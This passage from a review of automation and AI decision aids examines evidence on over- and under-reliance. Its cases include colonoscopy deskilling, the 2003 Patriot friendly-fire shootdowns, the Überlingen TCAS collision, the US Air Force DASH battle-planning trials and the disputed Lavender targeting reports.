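Bainbridge argued that people who leave work to a machine lose the skill to do it themselves. Short experiments can hardly test this, and the best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths during the examination. The AI helps doctors while it is switched on. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors using the AI found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it.

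Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, either in the three months before the centres introduced it or in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

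A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but it may not be a loss of skill. The study did not assign the periods at random, so differences in the patients, the season or other changes at the centres may explain part of it. Once a centre has the AI, the patients examined without it may also differ from those examined with it. After the researchers adjusted for several factors, the odds of detection were still only 0.69 times as high after the AI arrived as before, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may simply have searched less carefully because they had become used to the AI's help. That would harm patients just as much, but would probably be easier to reverse.

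If both figures are taken at face value, a doctor gains about 14 points with the AI and loses 6 without it, so the AI helps overall if it is available in more than about 30% of examinations. This is a rough estimate because the two studies had different doctors and patients. The gain may also shrink if doctors search less carefully, since the AI can highlight only what the camera shows.

Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after they had worked with AI. Results from the Penda rollout hint at the opposite effect. The share of visits in which the officer's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that officers learned from the tool. An aid that comments on people's work leaves them to do it first, whereas an aid that highlights growths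 does part of the searching for them. But the officers knew that the tool was checking their notes and that colleagues would see their results, so they may have been more careful only while it was on. Penda could test this by hiding the alerts from some experienced users for a few weeks, since the system can already record alerts without displaying them.

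## Accidents and military trials

An accident investigation examines a single case in great detail, whereas researchers can count thousands of decisions made in courts and clinics. Investigators can often use flight recorders, radio recordings and interviews to establish what a system displayed, what people did and in what order. This evidence can show that a particular failure is possible, but not how common it is, because nobody investigates the flights on which the same mistake did no harm. Investigators also have to guess what would have happened without the system. Knowing how the case ended can also make a warning sign look more obvious to them than it was at the time.

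### Two friendly aircraft shot down

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard.

Patriot's computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode makes Patriot more than a decision aid, because the operator can only veto its decisions, as with management by exception in the unmanned-aircraft experiment.

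The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The Tornado's descent fitted the computer's criteria, which covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

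The battery also sent a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's identification equipment should answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that its crew did not know about. The computer also used the lack of a reply to classify the track, so it gave the Patriot crew no independent evidence. All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

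According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The difference matters because a minute may be long enough to check with a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". The crew relied too much on the system, but the findings do not show that a more sceptical crew with the same information would have held fire.

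After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before anything was fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this contributed to the next accident. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at once. The Patriot missile found no ballistic missile and hit the F/A-18 instead. The officer either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure.

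The official account differs slightly. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft. If all three groups were looking at the same false track, their agreement was little stronger as evidence than one group's judgement.

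### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and at least eight of these engagements succeeded. Friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The two shootdowns were therefore 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, but there was only about one for every 20,000 friendly flights.

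These numbers show why a very accurate classifier can still give unreliable warnings. Suppose the computer mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over the whole war, it would give about four false warnings and nine real ones, so almost a third of its warnings would be false. The actual number of false warnings may have been higher than two, because counting shootdowns leaves out false warnings that didn't end in a hit.

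The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control. It also cautioned that the data were often too limited to determine the exact causes of the accidents.

### What the crews had learned

After the accidents, Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's research on the vigilance of Patriot operators. He traces the problem to decisions made long before the war. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operators did not learn this in training. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army used less experienced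 crews and trained them less.

An Army inquiry found that this training consisted largely of "rote drills". Crews became good at standard procedures but had little practice with ambiguous tracks. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Bainbridge had predicted this kind of decline. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) also names skill decay and lost situation awareness as the main problems when operators become supervisors of an automated system. Hawley concludes that such a system is in effect fully automatic if its crew is inadequately trained, even if the crew can stop it.

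This explanation is plausible, but it is not based on a comparison of crews with different training. Hawley had also warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he was not a neutral observer. A 2006 test of upgraded Patriot software offers some support, because mistakes like those in Iraq were still frequent. But the crews in that test were also poorly trained, so it cannot separate the effects of training from those of the software.

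The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added more oversight of decisions to fire. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The Air Force had taken a more drastic step during the war, barring Patriot crews after the second shootdown from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another such accident less likely, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction's effect on defence against them was never tested.

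### The collision over Überlingen

The Patriot crews acted on a false classification. A year earlier, the crew of a Russian airliner had rejected correct advice.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near the German town of Überlingen. Both had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision is imminent, tells them to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both flights. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

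| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev starts to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
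| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

All 71 people died. A co-pilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight had twice pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The first time, the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

In decision-aid terms, this was under-reliance on TCAS, but the crew deferred to air traffic control rather than simply trusting their own judgement. The airline's operations manual gave them some reason to do so. It prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice, but its description of the system also gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator, because the available simulators did not have it.

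The controller knew less than the crew assumed. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and he did not know that maintenance work had disabled a visual warning of converging aircraft. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him because of a telephone fault. The Zurich controller did not know what TCAS had advised, because the system did not send its advice to the ground.

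The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. They had been watching the other aircraft on their display and were unsure what to do, and his instruction seemed to end their uncertainty. This would be consistent with experiments in which early advice had more influence, but the investigators could not test what the crew would have done without the instruction.

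The controller's plan depended on the Boeing staying at 36,000 feet, while the TCAS plan depended on the Tupolev climbing. Either might have worked if both crews had followed it, so better judgement about which source of advice is usually right would not fully solve the problem. The BFU therefore recommended a rule that pilots must follow TCAS, whatever a controller says before, during or after its advice, unless doing so is too dangerous. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's report as calling this the only procedure consistent with how TCAS is meant to work.

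The same rule would be wrong for Patriot. An unnecessary climb usually does little harm, but a Patriot crew that follows a false warning may kill a friendly pilot. The two aircraft were closing at about 700 knots in the dark, too fast for the pilots to avoid each other by sight, and the pilots had no better evidence than TCAS. In the case of Patriot, neighbouring batteries or headquarters may have information that the computer lacks.

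### Battle plans in eight seconds

More recently, the US Air Force has tested AI tools that propose complete courses of action. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), companies build prototypes and military staff try them in simulated operations.

DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, was about choosing aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the AI produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, said that not all of the AI's plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a target under cloud. The developers had only two weeks to build their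 tools, which he said was too short to include all the necessary checks.

The Air Force's account was more positive. Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. This does not contradict the general, since people's plans may have contained errors too. Henley also reports that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

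Checking the plans could remove much of the speed advantage. If an officer spends one minute on each of the ten plans, the whole process takes about ten minutes instead of eight seconds. Staff take 16 minutes, but they already know the reasoning behind their own three plans. Some lists are much longer. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody could check that many in a battle, so the software would have to narrow them down, and the officer would depend on how it did so.

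### Why 97% against 48% needs care

DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British participants. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

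In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, explained some of the gap. The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The trial used unclassified approximations of the networks and data that staff normally work with, so that companies could take part without a long security review. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot or misremembered parts of it.

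The company behind the best tool had also standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. A fairer test might give the human planners equally well-organised material. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general, which would favour the AI even if the typical tool were no better than the typical planner. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that can be carried out.

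The rise from DASH-2 to DASH-3 does not prove that developers had fixed the earlier mistakes, because the tasks were different. The DASH-3 simulation also did not fully include weather. The organisers introduced some weather effects by hand, such as an airfield closure, so the trial may not have tested the kind of error Claude had described.

Most importantly, the published percentages compare plans, not the decisions of commanders who use them. If 3% of a tool's plans are unworkable and the errors are independent, about 26% of lists of ten will contain at least one bad plan. A commander who chose at random from these lists would pick a bad plan 3% of the time. The rate would be lower for a commander who could spot the flaws and higher for one who was drawn to the flawed plans, like the pilots who accepted the eastern route or the operators misled in Cummings's missile experiment.

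Researchers could measure this by planting some bad plans in the lists and recording which plan each commander chose. One DASH-3 participant said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that they had increased her trust in the system. Her increased trust may be a sensible reaction to a useful first draft, but her comment does not show whether she would notice what was wrong with the remaining 20%.

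### Knowing a little about AI

Officers who know more about AI might be better at deciding when to follow it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this by asking members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to defer to it too much, but this levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

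If the same is true of military staff, a short introductory course could make some of them more deferential. But the researchers did not assign people different amounts of knowledge, so something else about the more knowledgeable participants may explain the pattern. Officers identifying real aircraft also have more training than the participants and far more at stake.

### Recommended targets in real operations

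The basic facts about how people review targets in real operations can be in dispute. In April 2024, +972 Magazine cited unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said that the military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

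If the officers' account is accurate, the review could not have caught the most serious mistakes, because confirming that a target is a man does not show whether he is a militant. If the military's account is accurate, analysts had a chance to catch them, but how often they did is unknown. Measuring that would require records of the system's output, the analyst's decision and who the person really was for a sample of cases. After a strike, the military may never learn who the person was, much as a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.
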